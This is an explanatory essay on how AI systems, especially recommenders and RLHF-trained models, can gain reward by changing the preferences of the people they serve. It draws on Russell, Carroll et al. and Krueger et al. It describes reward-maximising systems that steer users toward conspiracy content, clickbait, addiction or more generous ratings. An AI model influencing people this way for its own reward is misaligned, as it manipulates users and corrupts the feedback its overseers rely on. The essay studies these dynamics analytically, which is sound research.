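# Preferences shaped by the AI systems that satisfy them

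## What it means for a provider to shape the wants it satisfies

An AI system that gives people what they want can also change what they want. These effects are hard to separate because the same product records a person's choices, responds to them and influences the next ones. Philosophers and economists wrote about wants that depend on their own satisfaction long before such products existed, and computer scientists have since begun writing about them too.

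Suppose a woman likes live jazz and asks her AI assistant for more of it. The assistant can search the listings, buy tickets and move a meeting so that she reaches the club on time. Or it can play her recordings every evening, picking each night's set by what kept her listening the night before, until after some months she would rather stay in with headphones. In the second case, her want has changed to fit what the assistant can supply for almost nothing. She ends up with what she wants either way, and would probably call herself satisfied. She may even be right to prefer the headphones. But we can't tell from her satisfaction alone whether the assistant met her original want or changed it.

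### What counts as a want

A preference, or want, is a person's disposition to favour one thing over another. It can show in what she chooses (economists call this revealed preference), what she says (stated preference), or what she would endorse on reflection, and these can conflict. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the economist Paul Samuelson proposed in 1938 to define preference by choice, without reference to mental states. This definition is convenient for anyone who holds a log of clicks, but the log can't show why someone watches videos until two in the morning. She may like the videos more than sleep, or she may like sleep more and be bad at stopping. *Recognising the importance of preference change* (Franklin, Ashton and colleagues, 2022) cites a formal result by Armstrong and Mindermann that nobody can work out both a person's preferences and how rational she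 is from her behaviour without adding normative assumptions.

People's behaviour can change without their preferences changing. *Endogenous Preferences* (Bowles, 1998), a survey of how markets and other economic institutions affect what people value, supplies a useful test, which is whether the new preference goes with the person into situations unlike the one that produced it. Suppose a jazz lover stops going to concerts after her AI assistant stops mentioning them. If that is the only reason she stays in, she still wants to go, but if she turns down a friend's spare ticket, she probably doesn't.

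A person's preference is satisfied when the world is as she prefers it to be, whether or not she feels satisfied. *Desire-Fulfillment Theory* (Heathwood 2014) sets out this standard reading and illustrates it with a case from Derek Parfit, who imagines meeting a stranger with an apparently fatal disease and strongly wanting him to recover. The stranger does recover, but the two never meet again. Parfit's desire is satisfied even though he never learns of the recovery and feels nothing. A five-star rating from a contented user therefore does not measure preference satisfaction, since a person can feel content while the world is not as she wants it.

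The provider is the AI system together with the company that runs it. The definition includes the company because it decides what the system should aim at and earns money from the result. Preferences are endogenous when they depend on the process meant to satisfy them, and exogenous when they are fixed beforehand. Economists have modeled endogenous preferences. *A theory of markets, institutions, and endogenous preferences*, for instance, treats people's attitudes to risk as a product of the market risks they have faced.

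A preference shift is a change in what a person wants that would not have happened without the system's actions. Pettigrew (2021) points out in *Autonomy for Changing Selves* that values can change gradually or abruptly, through outside forces, from within, or with no particular trigger. So comparing what the jazz lover wanted in January with what she wanted in June can't establish that her assistant changed her. We would also need to know what she would have wanted in June without the assistant.

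### Four ways wants change

The simplest way for a person's wants to change is for the person to learn a fact. In one of Heathwood's examples, a man badly wants a slice of cherry pie and does not know that he has developed a severe allergy to cherries. If he is told, he will probably stop wanting the slice, while his more basic wish not to be ill will remain the same. Theorists have found this kind of change the easiest to handle. Cadilhac, Asher and colleagues write in *Preference Change* that most models of rational action let preferences change only when beliefs do. A provider can still have some influence over this kind of change by selecting which facts to mention.

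People also find out what they like by trying it. James Griffin, another philosopher Heathwood discusses, remarks that a gift of caviar would do him no good unless it came as part of some training for his palate. No description of the taste could replace that training. The training partly reveals what he likes and partly creates a new taste, and I doubt anyone could say in what proportion.

Habits can form with little attention. Bowles reports that likings that begin with mere exposure or repetition can become lasting reasons for behaviour, and that they spread from one part of life to another. He cites Robert Karasek's study of the Swedish labour force between 1968 and 1974, when employers were experimenting with redesigning jobs. Workers whose jobs became more passive also became more passive in their leisure and in politics, without anyone persuading them to. The result was significant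 in eight of the nine groups Karasek examined.

In persuasion, unlike habit, somebody intends the change and argues, appeals or presses for it. Advertising and religious instruction are familiar examples. Bowles considers deliberate influence important but notes that other influences look at least as powerful where studies exist.

In practice the four overlap. A good persuader supplies facts, and a playlist offers trial and repetition at once. Still, it matters which of them contributed most to a change. A man who gives up cherry pie after hearing about his allergy can say why his want changed and check whether the reason is true, while Karasek's workers may not have noticed any change.

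### The argument from abundance

Hopes for a future with advanced AI often rest on an argument that goes roughly like this:

1. AI does most work at low cost, so most goods and services become cheap.
2. When most goods and services are cheap, people get most of what they want.
3. A future in which people get most of what they want is a good future.
4. So, if humanity avoids catastrophe, the future with advanced AI is good.

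The first step is debatable. *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (Ruan, 2026) lists things that may stay scarce even when machine intelligence is plentiful, including energy, land, human attention, care and positional goods (goods whose worth depends on other people not having them). But even if the first step holds, the argument needs an unstated premise, that what people want is fixed independently of whoever supplies it. Without that premise, the second step can come true for reasons that have little to do with abundance. The provider can leave the world much as it was and lower or redirect people's wants to fit it.

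Another of Parfit's cases, which Heathwood also retells, is an extreme example. Parfit offers to inject you with an addictive drug. You will wake every morning with a very strong desire for another dose, and he will supply every dose. If your life goes better the more of your desires are fulfilled, you should accept, because you would have a strong desire fulfilled every day for the rest of your life. Parfit thinks few people would accept. He is the provider in this case. He creates the want and always satisfies it, so he would score perfectly on any count of satisfied wants.

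Ruan raises the same worry about AI, that a system may become very good at "satisfying wants it helps to induce, intensify, or narrow." The claim is conceptual, and the preprint doesn't estimate how often this happens. It also doesn't show that every want a provider has influenced is worthless, since the man with the allergy is better off for the change. But when a provider has shaped people's wants, we can't infer that their lives are good from the fact that those wants are satisfied without knowing how the wants came about.

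### Why a "common-sense utopia" might fall short

Moorhouse and MacAskill (2025) also reject the abundance argument in *No Easy Eutopia*, but mostly on other grounds. They call its moral outlook "easygoing liberalism", the view that the future will be mostly great if people have material plenty and can live as they choose. They then describe a future that should satisfy this view. A hundred billion people are alive at any one time, wonderfully happy and free to do almost anything that harms nobody. Bargaining has replaced war, nature has recovered, and animals hardly suffer.

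The inhabitants of such a world could still be making a grave moral error without noticing. They might treat conscious digital beings as property. Their world might have far fewer flourishing lives than it could have had, which matters a great deal if more such lives make a world better. Or they might have acted on a wrong theory of wellbeing. Moorhouse and MacAskill observe that the main theories (pleasant experience, getting what one wants, or a list of goods such as knowledge and friendship) have similar practical implications today but could diverge sharply in a civilisation able to design minds. For example, a designed mind might have every preference satisfied but few good experiences.

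Their toy model shows how one flaw could greatly reduce the value of a future. It treats that value as the product of several independent factors, each drawn at random between 0 and 1. With five factors, the average future scores about 0.03, and a future better than 99.9 per cent of the others scores only about 0.48. These scores are low because the factors are multiplied. Averaging them instead would give the typical future a score of 0.5, so a reader who thinks that great happiness can make up for a lack of diversity has little reason to accept the model's numbers.

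The conclusion is also stronger than it first sounds. Moorhouse and MacAskill define a future as less than half as good as a near-best one if a coin-flip between the near-best future and human extinction would be better than having that future for certain. Anyone who says that the common-sense utopia falls below half must therefore prefer the coin-flip to it. They admit that this is not intuitively obvious, and much of their case for it rests on scale, which an easygoing liberal may not care about. MacAskill (2025) nevertheless says in *Better Futures* that his own view is close to the claim that humanity, if it survives, should expect a future less than a tenth as good as the best feasible ones.

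Moorhouse and MacAskill write that people in the future could engineer their own preferences and those of their offspring so that they are highly satisfied with "tragically mediocre circumstances." An easygoing liberal can't dismiss this as a matter of scale, because it concerns the one thing she cares about, people living as they want. In this scenario people make the changes themselves, but a provider could also make them, even if people hadn't asked for them.

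### Families, schools and markets did it first

Wants have never been fixed independently of the institutions that serve them. Thomas Hobbes asked readers to imagine men who spring from the earth fully grown, like mushrooms, and Bowles complains that economists have reasoned about such men ever since. He collects a good deal of evidence against this assumption. A 1959 study of 79 mostly non-literate societies found that how a society got its food predicted whether it raised children to be compliant or assertive. On schools, Bowles pairs two small American studies from the 1970s. One found that supervisors gave better ratings to workers who were dependable, punctual and persevering, and the other found that pupils with the same traits got better grades.

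Bowles also reports an experiment on incentives in which Norman Frohlich and Joe Oppenheimer had groups of five decide how much to pay into a common pot. Under the standard rules, each player does best by paying nothing. For some groups, the experimenters assigned the payoffs at random among the players, so that self-interest favoured paying the maximum. After eight rounds, everyone played seven more under the standard rules. Among the groups that had been free to talk, those that had started with random payoffs now paid in significantly less than those that had played under the standard rules throughout, and their answers to a questionnaire suggested that fairness guided them less. The modified rules, which got good results without relying on the players' sense of fairness, seem to have weakened it. However, a fifteen-round laboratory game differs from a market, and Bowles concedes that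 little of his evidence would convince a confirmed sceptic.

He does think it enough to conclude that economists who ignore a policy's effect on preferences can neither predict its consequences accurately nor evaluate them coherently. The economists John Kenneth Galbraith and Friedrich Hayek had disagreed earlier, in a debate about advertising, over whether wants that producers have helped to create deserve any less weight.

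### What a provider adds

A recommender system picks items for each user, such as songs, videos, posts or products, from a large catalogue. According to Franklin and colleagues, it does this using records of past behaviour, often by assuming that a user will like what similar users liked. Many platforms have dropped user ratings because past behaviour predicts future behaviour better than ratings do. Commercial recommenders also aim to elicit behaviour, such as a click, a purchase or more time on the site. Measured use of this kind is called engagement.

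Many AI systems learn by reinforcement learning. The system acts, a rule called the reward function scores the action, and the system adjusts to make actions like those that scored highly more likely. For a chatbot, no simple rule can tell a good answer from a bad one, so developers use reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare or rate answers, a second model learns to predict their ratings, and the predicted rating becomes the reward. Training then moves the chatbot toward answers that people rate highly, which raises the question of whether a system can also earn reward by changing the people who supply it.

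An AI provider can record what each person does, change what that person sees next, and score the system on the person's response. A television advertiser, by contrast, shows millions of people the same thirty-second ad and later learns roughly whether sales changed, and a school teaches one syllabus to a whole class. No single part of what the provider does is new. A salesman on commission also adapts to his customer and gets paid on the result, but he deals with one customer at a time and only during working hours. The provider does this with all its users at once, every day, and can use the results for further training.

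Franklin and colleagues think the difference is large enough to need its own field, which they call Preference Science. In their framework, preferences shape behaviour, but behaviour often comes first and creates new preferences, and both are affected by the surroundings in which people choose and how easy they find an activity. Franklin and colleagues want researchers to separate permissible preference change from manipulation, and to consider which preferences people want to have and how they want those preferences to form. The article is a call for research and offers little evidence. For example, it cites a finding that recommenders will suggest extremist content to keep users engaged, but this does not show that the users came to want it.

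The computer scientist Stuart Russell has proposed that AI should aim to realise human preferences as fully as possible. Franklin and colleagues warn that any such attempt is futile unless its designers acknowledge that AI can change those preferences. "Incomplete" might be fairer than "futile", because a designer could still add what the proposal leaves out, which is whether to satisfy the preferences people had before the system influenced them or the ones they have afterwards.

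## Why a system rewarded for satisfying people can gain by changing them

In *Human Compatible* (2019), the book that sets out his proposal, Russell himself describes how a system could gain from the power to change preferences. His example is the algorithms that pick posts on social media, which companies typically design to maximise click-through, the probability that a user clicks on an item. Russell argues that changing people so that their clicks become easier to predict achieves this better than the obvious method of showing them things they like to click on. He adds that people with more extreme political views tend to be more predictable in what they click on.

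Suppose a moderate reader clicks on three items in ten even when the algorithm has found the best ten for her, and a partisan reader clicks on six. Better recommendations can't get the moderate past three, but turning her into a partisan can. The algorithm can do this without understanding politics, by trying things and keeping what earns clicks. In a passage of his book that Murray reproduces in *Algorithms That Change Us*, Russell grants that such algorithms "aren't particularly intelligent." Ashton and Franklin (2022) start from the same part of the book and call this an observer effect, because a system that learns people's preferences often influences those preferences. Russell sees it as one case of a general problem. Quanta Magazine's *Artificial Intelligence Will Do What We Ask. That’s a Problem* (2020) summarises his view that nobody can write a reward function that includes every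 goal and exception and weights them all correctly. A reward for clicks, for example, leaves out the exception that the system shouldn't earn them by changing the user.

The argument holds only if the score counts clicks whatever produced them, the algorithm's choices can change what people click on, and the changed people click more. The first condition is a matter of design, but the other two are factual claims about people. In *Is there evidence that recommender systems are changing*, a 2021 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, a reader who has heard Russell argue this repeatedly finds the claim "pretty bold and surprising" and asks what supports it. A formal model can show what follows if people are changeable and some changes raise the score, but it can't show whether those conditions hold.

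### A model in which the person's evaluation can change

The usual model of a system that acts step by step is the Markov decision process. At each step the world is in some state, the system takes an action, and a transition rule gives the probability of each possible next state. A reward function scores each step. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and the best policy is the one with the highest expected total score. The reward function stays the same throughout, so if it represents what a person wants, the model assumes that her preferences never change.

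Carroll, Foote, Russell and colleagues (2024) drop that assumption in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*. Their dynamic-reward Markov decision process keeps the states and actions and adds a set of conditions the person may be in, each written θ. Every θ has its own reward function, so the same event can score well under one θ and badly under another. The transition rule now gives the probabilities of both the next state and the next θ, given the current state, the current θ and the system's action. A single action can therefore change both the world and the person. For example, an assistant that plays a recording fills the room with music and may also leave the listener a little fonder of recordings.

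Carroll and colleagues call θ a cognitive state, which includes anything that affects how the person rates what the system does, such as her beliefs and emotions as well as her preferences. They define her reward function as whatever the best available technique for learning people's evaluations would produce if applied to her now. Such techniques can mistake errors for preferences, for example by inferring that a weak chess player is trying to lose. Carroll and colleagues don't think that a person who doesn't want breakfast because she has just eaten it should normally count as having a new reward function. But they doubt that any technique will fully separate preferences from everything else that affects a rating. A result about θ is therefore about preferences as the provider measures them, which may not be the ones the person would endorse on reflection.

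The model leaves open which θ should score each step. One natural choice is the θ that the person has at that step, and Carroll and colleagues call the resulting total the real-time reward:

$$U_{RT} = \sum_{t=0}^{H-1} R_{\theta_t}(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1})$$

Here *t* numbers the steps, *s* is the state of the world, *a* is the system's action, and *R* with the subscript θ is the person's reward function at step *t*. *H* is the optimisation horizon, the number of steps that count. The system looks for the policy with the highest expected total reward over those steps.

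This objective has some appeal, since the person living through a moment seems the right judge of it. It is also close to what a recommender maximises when a company trains it by reinforcement learning on clicks, because a click on Tuesday comes from the user as she is on Tuesday. The company need never have thought about whose preferences to use. (Scoring every step by the preferences the person started with raises a different problem, that of freezing them.)

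The system's earlier actions affect the later θ. The system can therefore raise the total either by doing better under the person's present evaluation or by moving her to one that gives higher scores, and the formula counts both kinds of gain in the same way.

### Bob and the conspiracy content

In Carroll and colleagues' main example, an AI system can either show a man called Bob conspiracy content or do nothing. If it shows him the content, he is a conspiracy theorist at the next step. If it does nothing, he is his natural self at the next step, whatever he was before. Natural Bob scores the content at −100 and doing nothing at 10, while Bob the conspiracy theorist scores them at 100 and −100.

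The first time the system shows Bob the content, he still has his natural preferences, so that step scores −100. Every later showing scores 100, because by then he wants it. Over *H* steps, constant influence scores −100 + 100(*H* − 1), or 100*H* − 200, and leaving him alone scores 10*H*. Influence scores higher when 100*H* − 200 > 10*H*, or when *H* is greater than about 2.2. Since *H* is a whole number, this first happens at a horizon of three steps.

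| Horizon (steps) | Always do nothing | Always influence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | −100 |
| 2 | 20 | 0 |
| 3 | 30 | 100 |
| 4 | 40 | 200 |
| 10 | 100 | 800 |

Mixing the two actions doesn't help over three steps. For instance, if the system waits one step before it starts, it earns only 10 − 100 + 100 = 10.

Even if Bob scored the first showing at −1,000 instead of −100, influencing him would still earn the system more reward over 13 or more steps. The system loses reward for his original objection only once, but gains reward from his changed preferences at every later step.

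One objection is that Bob's score for the first showing should grow with the horizon, because if he dreads becoming a conspiracy theorist, he should dread ten years of it more than a day. Carroll and colleagues answer that the converted Bob could then raise his own scores to restore the result, natural Bob could respond, and so on without end. I don't find this fully satisfying, since Bob can dread a long conversion more than a short one without trying to outweigh his converted self's scores. His dread is a meta-preference, a preference about which preferences to have, and the model can't express it directly. Carroll and colleagues concede this and suggest that future versions could let reward functions score the change from one θ to another.

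Adding up the scores also assumes that both Bobs use the same scale, so that 100 points from one are worth 100 from the other. In an example from the paper's appendix, a person in her original condition gives 5 points when the system does nothing and 0 when it influences her. In her influenced condition, she gives 25 and 20 for the same actions. She prefers the system to do nothing by 5 points in both conditions, but if it influences her, she scores everything 20 points higher at the next step. Over three steps, doing nothing earns 15, while influencing her twice and then stopping earns 0 + 20 + 25, or 45. The best policy under real-time reward is therefore to influence her at every step except the last. She never wants the system to do this, and the total is higher only because she has become a more generous rater.

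Carroll and colleagues also use Bob's numbers in a different example. Diana is tired and scrolling, and an AI personal trainer can nudge her to work out. While tired, she scores a nudge at −100 and being left alone at 10. Once energised, she scores a nudge at 100 and its absence at −100, and she wants to be nudged even when she is tired. Many people would want the trainer to push Diana a little but would not want the other system to convert Bob. The two cases are mathematically identical, so any formula that uses only these numbers gives the same result for both. An incentive to influence someone is therefore not always a design fault. The worry is that the system has the same incentive whether or not anybody would defend the change.

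### What the length of the horizon does

In this model, influence, like any preference shift, is a departure from how the person's θ would have developed if the system had done nothing. The system has an influence incentive when every highest-scoring policy influences her, even if the influence is only a side effect. The weak point of this definition is the idea of doing nothing, which is clear enough for a trainer who stays silent but not for a news feed, which has to show something.

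For a simple class of cases, Carroll and colleagues prove that a long enough horizon always creates an influence incentive under real-time reward. The cases have these features:

- The world has a finite number of states, and nothing in it happens by chance.
- The person has two possible reward functions, the one she starts with and one that a particular action would give her.
- The system can reach a state in which that action is available.
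- Once changed, she cannot change back.

The theorem compares the long-run average reward per step that the system could earn from her after changing her with the most it could average if it never changed her. If the first is higher by some fixed margin, every optimal policy changes her once the horizon is long enough. In the proof, changing her takes a fixed number of steps, so the system loses only a fixed amount of reward in getting there. The gain from the margin grows with every step and eventually exceeds that loss.

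The theorem doesn't cover Bob, because he reverts as soon as the system stops. The arithmetic still gives the same result for him, so irreversible change is enough to create an incentive in these cases but isn't necessary. The theorem also doesn't show that the margin exists for real people. If people always clicked less after a feed changed them, a longer horizon would increase the system's incentive to leave them unchanged. But a real person could end up in many conditions other than her present one, and it would be a coincidence if none of them produced more clicks.

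Some researchers have therefore recommended short horizons, but others have described systems that look only one step ahead and still have an incentive to influence people. Carroll and colleagues explain the disagreement by pointing out that the horizon affects influence in three separate ways.

The training horizon, meaning the number of steps in each stretch the system trains on, limits what the system can do. Some influence takes time, such as teaching someone a complex concept. If that takes 20 steps, a system trained on ten-step stretches can never do it in training. A longer horizon makes more of this slow influence possible without ruling out anything that was possible before.

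Whether influence is worthwhile also depends on the horizon. In Bob's case, recovering the initial loss takes three steps.

But a short horizon can also make a system ignore the later harm from its influence, as it does with clickbait. A misleading headline gets a higher reward from a trusting user today than honest news would, but it leaves her disillusioned with the recommendations, and she gives lower rewards from then on. A system that optimizes only the next reward therefore serves clickbait to every user who still trusts it. A system with a longer horizon serves news, except perhaps at the last step, when it has no later reward to lose. According to Carroll and colleagues, avoiding clickbait was one of YouTube's motives for exploring longer horizons. The short horizon is worse here for the user, and also for the company if her disillusionment eventually lowers the figures it tracks.

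These effects can oppose each other in a single case. In another of the appendix examples, doing nothing earns 1 point per step. Influence loses 10 points at each of the first two steps, then earns 9 points at the third and one point less at each step after that. After five steps, influence has earned a total of 4 points and doing nothing has earned 5. Influence leads by 10 to 6 after six steps and is still ahead after 15, by 19 to 15, but from step 16 onward it is behind. Lengthening the horizon from five steps to ten would therefore create an influence incentive, and lengthening it from ten to twenty would remove it.

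Real systems can influence people in several ways at once, and each may start and stop increasing the system's reward at different horizons. Carroll and colleagues describe a hypothetical recommender whose designers lengthen its horizon to eliminate clickbait, which lets it learn to make people addicted. No horizon is safe in general, but a designer who knows which kind of influence to prevent can still choose a better one.

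### From an incentive to a behaviour

The argument so far concerns the policies that would score best, but a company deploys whatever policy its training process finds. An incentive to influence users becomes a behaviour only if training comes across a policy that influences them and the benefit shows up in the training score. A system that gets credit only for the next click gains nothing from making a click more likely next month. Popular accounts tend to skip this step. CITRIS, a University of California research institute, reports that certain recommender systems "try to manipulate" users, but the study behind the report, an earlier one by Carroll and others, used simulated users. In 2024, Carroll and colleagues still considered it an open question whether real recommenders trained by reinforcement learning discover harmful long-term strategies.

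In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) call an incentive present if some behaviour would improve the system's performance. The incentive is revealed if the system would learn that behaviour given enough capacity and training, and hidden if it would not. It is pursued if the system actually behaves that way. Training a recommender to optimise only for immediate results can hide the incentive to change its users. Krueger and colleagues investigate how reliably that incentive stays hidden. They note that the same question arises when a system is trained on people's feedback, since it can do well by making people easier to satisfy.

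Krueger and colleagues tested this with a small game based on the prisoner's dilemma, in which a player plays against its own previous move. Cooperating lowers the player's reward by half a point now and raises it by a full point at the next step. Bob's payoffs follow the same pattern, a loss followed by a larger gain. The researchers trained the players only on the reward of the present step, so a player that learned to maximize that reward would never cooperate. Under ordinary training, the players behaved as intended and rarely acted on the incentive to cooperate for later reward.

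Krueger and colleagues then added an outer loop called population-based training, which runs many learners side by side, compares their scores at intervals, replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth, and randomly changes the training settings. Each learner still trained only on the present step, but in large populations the learners often came to cooperate. Learners that happened to cooperate a lot had better scores at the comparisons, so the outer loop copied them. Larger populations and more frequent comparisons made cooperation more likely. A second test, in which a learner could make one number easier to predict by giving a wrong prediction for another, had similar results.

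The outer loop's longer time horizon partly explains the cooperation. When Krueger and colleagues replaced the loop with one that maximised the summed reward between comparisons, cooperation appeared only if the interval was longer than one step. But population-based training produced cooperation even with one-step intervals. They suggest that a learner that cooperates now probably also cooperated on the previous step, so it is already receiving the benefit when the comparison takes place. Such a correlation can also mislead a learner with no outer loop. When they set Q-learning, a standard method that estimates the value of each action from experience, to count only immediate reward, it kept cooperating 80 to 90 per cent of the time in three out of five runs.

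These are tiny games, so Krueger and colleagues also built a toy news recommender. At each step a simulated user arrives, the recommender chooses an article type for the top position, and the user clicks on something. Seeing a topic at the top always increases that type of user's interest in it, and users become more or less likely to return depending on how much the top article interests them. The recommender is scored on how accurately it predicts clicks. Population-based training raised accuracy faster than ordinary training did, and changed users' interests faster and further. At low accuracy, however, it changed interests less than ordinary training did. It changed them more only above 60 per cent accuracy, which suggests that a recommender has to be fairly good before it can benefit from changing its audience.

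This simulation shows that an outer loop can speed up and enlarge a change in people that would happen anyway. It can't show that recommenders cause such changes, because Krueger and colleagues, as they acknowledge, built that effect into it. It also shows that a recommender can become more accurate by driving away the people who are hard to predict, without changing what anyone wants. After a few hundred steps, the simulated audience usually consisted of a single type of user because the others had stopped coming. Someone who looks only at the site's overall figures could easily mistake this loss of users for a shift in preferences.

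A company that tests versions of its product against each other adds an outer loop of optimisation. Suppose it tests two versions on people like Bob, one that pushes conspiracy content every day and one that never does, and keeps the version with the higher total. In a two-day test, the harmless version wins by 20 to 0. In a three-day test, the conspiracy version wins by 100 to 30. If the company ignores the first day to give users time to settle in, the conspiracy version wins even when only one day is measured, by 100 to 10, because Bob objected only on the first day. Neither version needs to plan or contain a model of Bob. The length of the test acts as the optimisation horizon, whatever horizon the engineers used in training.

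Selection can work this way only if one of the versions already influences people, even if by accident, and the difference is large enough to stand out from the noise in the data. Companies that run many long tests on many users will meet those conditions more often than companies that run a few short ones. Krueger and colleagues tried to keep learners from benefiting from their own earlier influence by rotating them among copies of the environment. A company could do the equivalent by moving users between versions every day. Rotation greatly reduced the problem in the small games but did not work well in the toy recommender.

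Ordinary retraining can have a similar effect. Carroll and colleagues take the case of a recommender that predicts, for each video, how long the user's whole session will last if she watches it next, then shows her the video with the highest prediction. YouTube was optimising session watch time like this in 2016. The system makes one choice at a time and plans no sequence, but the length of a session depends on what it recommends later. Each time the company deploys the recommender, collects new data and retrains the predictor, the new predictions reflect the system's own later choices, and the recommendations based on them improve. Updating the predictions and improving the recommendations are the two alternating steps of policy iteration, a textbook reinforcement-learning method. If the predictions are accurate enough, repeated retraining arrives at the policy that a system with the longer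 horizon would have chosen.

Carroll and colleagues therefore suggest defining a recommender's horizon as the longest period covered by any metric the company optimises, rather than relying on the model's own objective. They also list reasons why the result may hold only loosely in practice. Long-term metrics are hard to predict, users and content keep changing while the system learns, and companies filter and reorder recommendations for other purposes, such as variety. When they wrote, researchers had not yet studied how much these factors weaken a deployed system's ability to influence its users.

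## What engagement-ranked feeds do to their users' preferences

Feeds that rank posts or videos by predicted engagement are the best place to look for preference shifts in real people rather than in a model. Over five billion people use social media, and some platforms let users turn the ranking off, so researchers can compare users with and without it.

Each round of an engagement-ranked feed has four steps. First, the system retrieves candidates, narrowing a huge catalogue to a set small enough to score. In 2023, X's ranked feed drew on accounts the user didn't follow as well as those she did (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, *The political effects of X’s feed algorithm*, 2026). Second, a model predicts how the user would react to each candidate, and the system ranks the candidates by those predictions. In April 2023 the platform, then still called Twitter, was predicting ten kinds of engagement,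 including retweeting, replying and lingering on a tweet for at least two minutes (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, 2023). Third, the system shows the top items and logs what the user does. Fourth, the company retrains the model on the logs before the next round.

The logs cover only the items that an earlier version of the model ranked highly. Suppose a man watches cooking videos every evening because his feed is full of them, and after some months comes to like them. His log now looks much like that of someone who always liked cooking, and it contains nothing about the gardening videos he never saw.

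In *Accounting for AI and Users Shaping One Another*, Dean, Dong and colleagues (2024) describe a recommender and its user as two coupled systems, where each one's output changes the other's internal state. They criticize standard recommender designs for estimating a viewer's preferences while implicitly treating them as fixed. In their toy example of a bored viewer, her watch time is the video's quality multiplied by her attention span, and after each video her attention span becomes half its old value plus the video's quality. With videos of quality 1, her attention span and watch time both settle at 2. If the quality drops to 0.5, her watch time falls to 1 at once and then slides toward 0.5 as her attention span shrinks. A system that assumes a fixed attention span would predict the first fall but not the second, and might attribute the second to a lack of interest that she had all along.

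### Why people click on things they would rather skip

Ranking by engagement also assumes that people want what they engage with. In *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) question this with the example of a party guest who eats nearly a whole bowl of crisps. The host may conclude that the guest loves crisps and refill the bowl, while the guest hopes somebody will move it out of reach.

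Their model divides the user into two decision-makers. System 1 is impulsive and reacts only to the item in front of it. System 2 looks ahead, and it decides whether to open the app in the first place. Whenever an item appeals to system 1, the user goes on to the next item without considering whether to stop. System 2 can end the visit only after an item that doesn't appeal to system 1. The model needs four quantities:

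- *v̄* is the average value of an item to system 2 while it is still interested.
- *W* is the value of whatever else the user could be doing.
- *q* is the probability, after each item, that system 2 wants another.
- *p* is the probability that an item appeals to system 1, which Kleinberg and colleagues call its moreishness.

A visit has two phases. At first system 2 wants to be there. This phase lasts 1/(1 − *q*) items on average, and each item brings a net gain of *v̄* − *W*. Then system 2 has had enough, but system 1 carries on for another *p*/(1 − *p*) items on average, each of which costs the user *W*. Adding the phases gives the expected utility *S* and the expected length *T* of a visit:

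$$E[S] = \frac{\bar{v} - W}{1-q} - \frac{pW}{1-p}, \qquad E[T] = \frac{1}{1-q} + \frac{p}{1-p}$$

If the utility would be negative, system 2 never opens the app. With *v̄* = 2 and *W* = 1, the formulas give these results:

| Content | *q* | *p* | Items per visit | Utility per visit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.8 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Holds system 2's interest longer | 0.9 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
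| Somewhat moreish | 0.8 | 0.5 | 6 | 4 |
| Very moreish | 0.8 | 0.8 | 9 | 1 |
| As moreish as the user will tolerate | 0.8 | 0.83 | 10 | 0 |
| More moreish still | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0 (she quits) | 0 |

A user who views ten items in a visit may be gaining twice as much as before or nothing at all, and a company that sees only the length of visits can't tell which. If it keeps making its content harder to stop consuming, visits will get longer until the user suddenly leaves. Kleinberg and colleagues connect this with heavy users who announce that they are deleting their accounts.

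Moreishness can benefit the user, because gripping content may also be better content. Suppose the value of an item is 2 + 0.8*p* instead of a constant 2. The user's utility then rises from 5 to 6 as *p* goes from 0 to 0.5. It then falls to zero just below *p* = 0.9, where visits are longest, at about 13.6 items. A company could therefore help its users by pursuing engagement up to a point, but it could not tell from its engagement figures where that point is.

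The company in this model wants only to make its users happy, so greed can't explain the failure. Users' preferences also stay the same over repeated visits, so engagement can diverge from the preferences users endorse even when no preferences change. The model treats system 2's preferences as the user's real ones, a normative assumption that some people would sometimes reject in favor of system 1.

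Showing people only what they endorse isn't an easy remedy either. In *Recommendation and Temptation*, Anwar, Dhillon and Schoenebeck (2025) recall that when one of them joined Netflix in its DVD-by-post days, the first film he or she ordered was the nearly four-hour *Lawrence of Arabia*, which he or she returned unwatched four months later. The same person finally watched it on a 15-hour flight, with little else to do. The recommender that Anwar and colleagues propose therefore weighs how much a person would gain from an item against how likely she is to choose it over the alternatives, including those outside the app.

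### What Twitter users said they wanted

Milli and colleagues measured the gap between engagement and stated preference on Twitter in February 2023. For each of 806 users, they collected the first ten tweets that the ranking algorithm would have shown and the ten newest tweets from accounts the user followed. They mixed the two sets and asked the user whether they wanted to see more tweets like each one.

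Users rated the algorithm's choices slightly higher overall than the chronological feed's, by 0.06 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how widely the answers vary), but they rated its political tweets lower, by 0.18. The algorithm's political tweets also expressed much more anger, by 0.75, and its selection left readers feeling worse about their political opponents, by 0.17. Twitter's own tests had found that people spend more time on the platform with the ranked feed, even though, for politics, it showed them less of what they said they wanted.

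Milli and colleagues then re-ranked each user's twenty or so tweets by their answers. The new feed was less angry and less partisan, but largely because it dropped tweets from the other side and attacks on the user's own side. Attacks on the other side stayed about as common. The small pool may partly explain this, since the algorithm had picked half the tweets and there may have been few civil ones from opponents. Still, people seem to want some partisanship on reflection, and a feed that followed their stated preferences would supply it.

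The audit covers one moment, so it can't detect a preference shift. The chronological feed is also an imperfect baseline, because people tend to follow accounts that the algorithm has shown them, and those accounts then appear in that feed.

### How much use people would rather avoid

A feed could also change wants through habit. The two-system model leaves this out because it assumes past visits don't affect what the user wants. In *Digital Addiction* (2021), Allcott, Gentzkow and Song tested for habit using a 2020 experiment with about 2,000 American adults. They tracked participants' time on Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers, and paid a randomly chosen group $2.50 for each hour that group's members cut over three weeks.

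While the payments lasted, the group used these apps 56 minutes a day less than the control group, a cut of 39 per cent. The difference was 19 minutes a day in the three weeks after the payments ended, and 12 in the following three weeks. So a period of lower use reduced people's demand for the apps, although much of the effect had worn off after six weeks. Participants had predicted this pattern quite accurately, but few seem to have acted on it. Those who knew that payments were coming could have made the later cuts easier by using the apps less beforehand, but they cut back only 12 per cent as much as the economic model predicts for people who take their habits fully into account.

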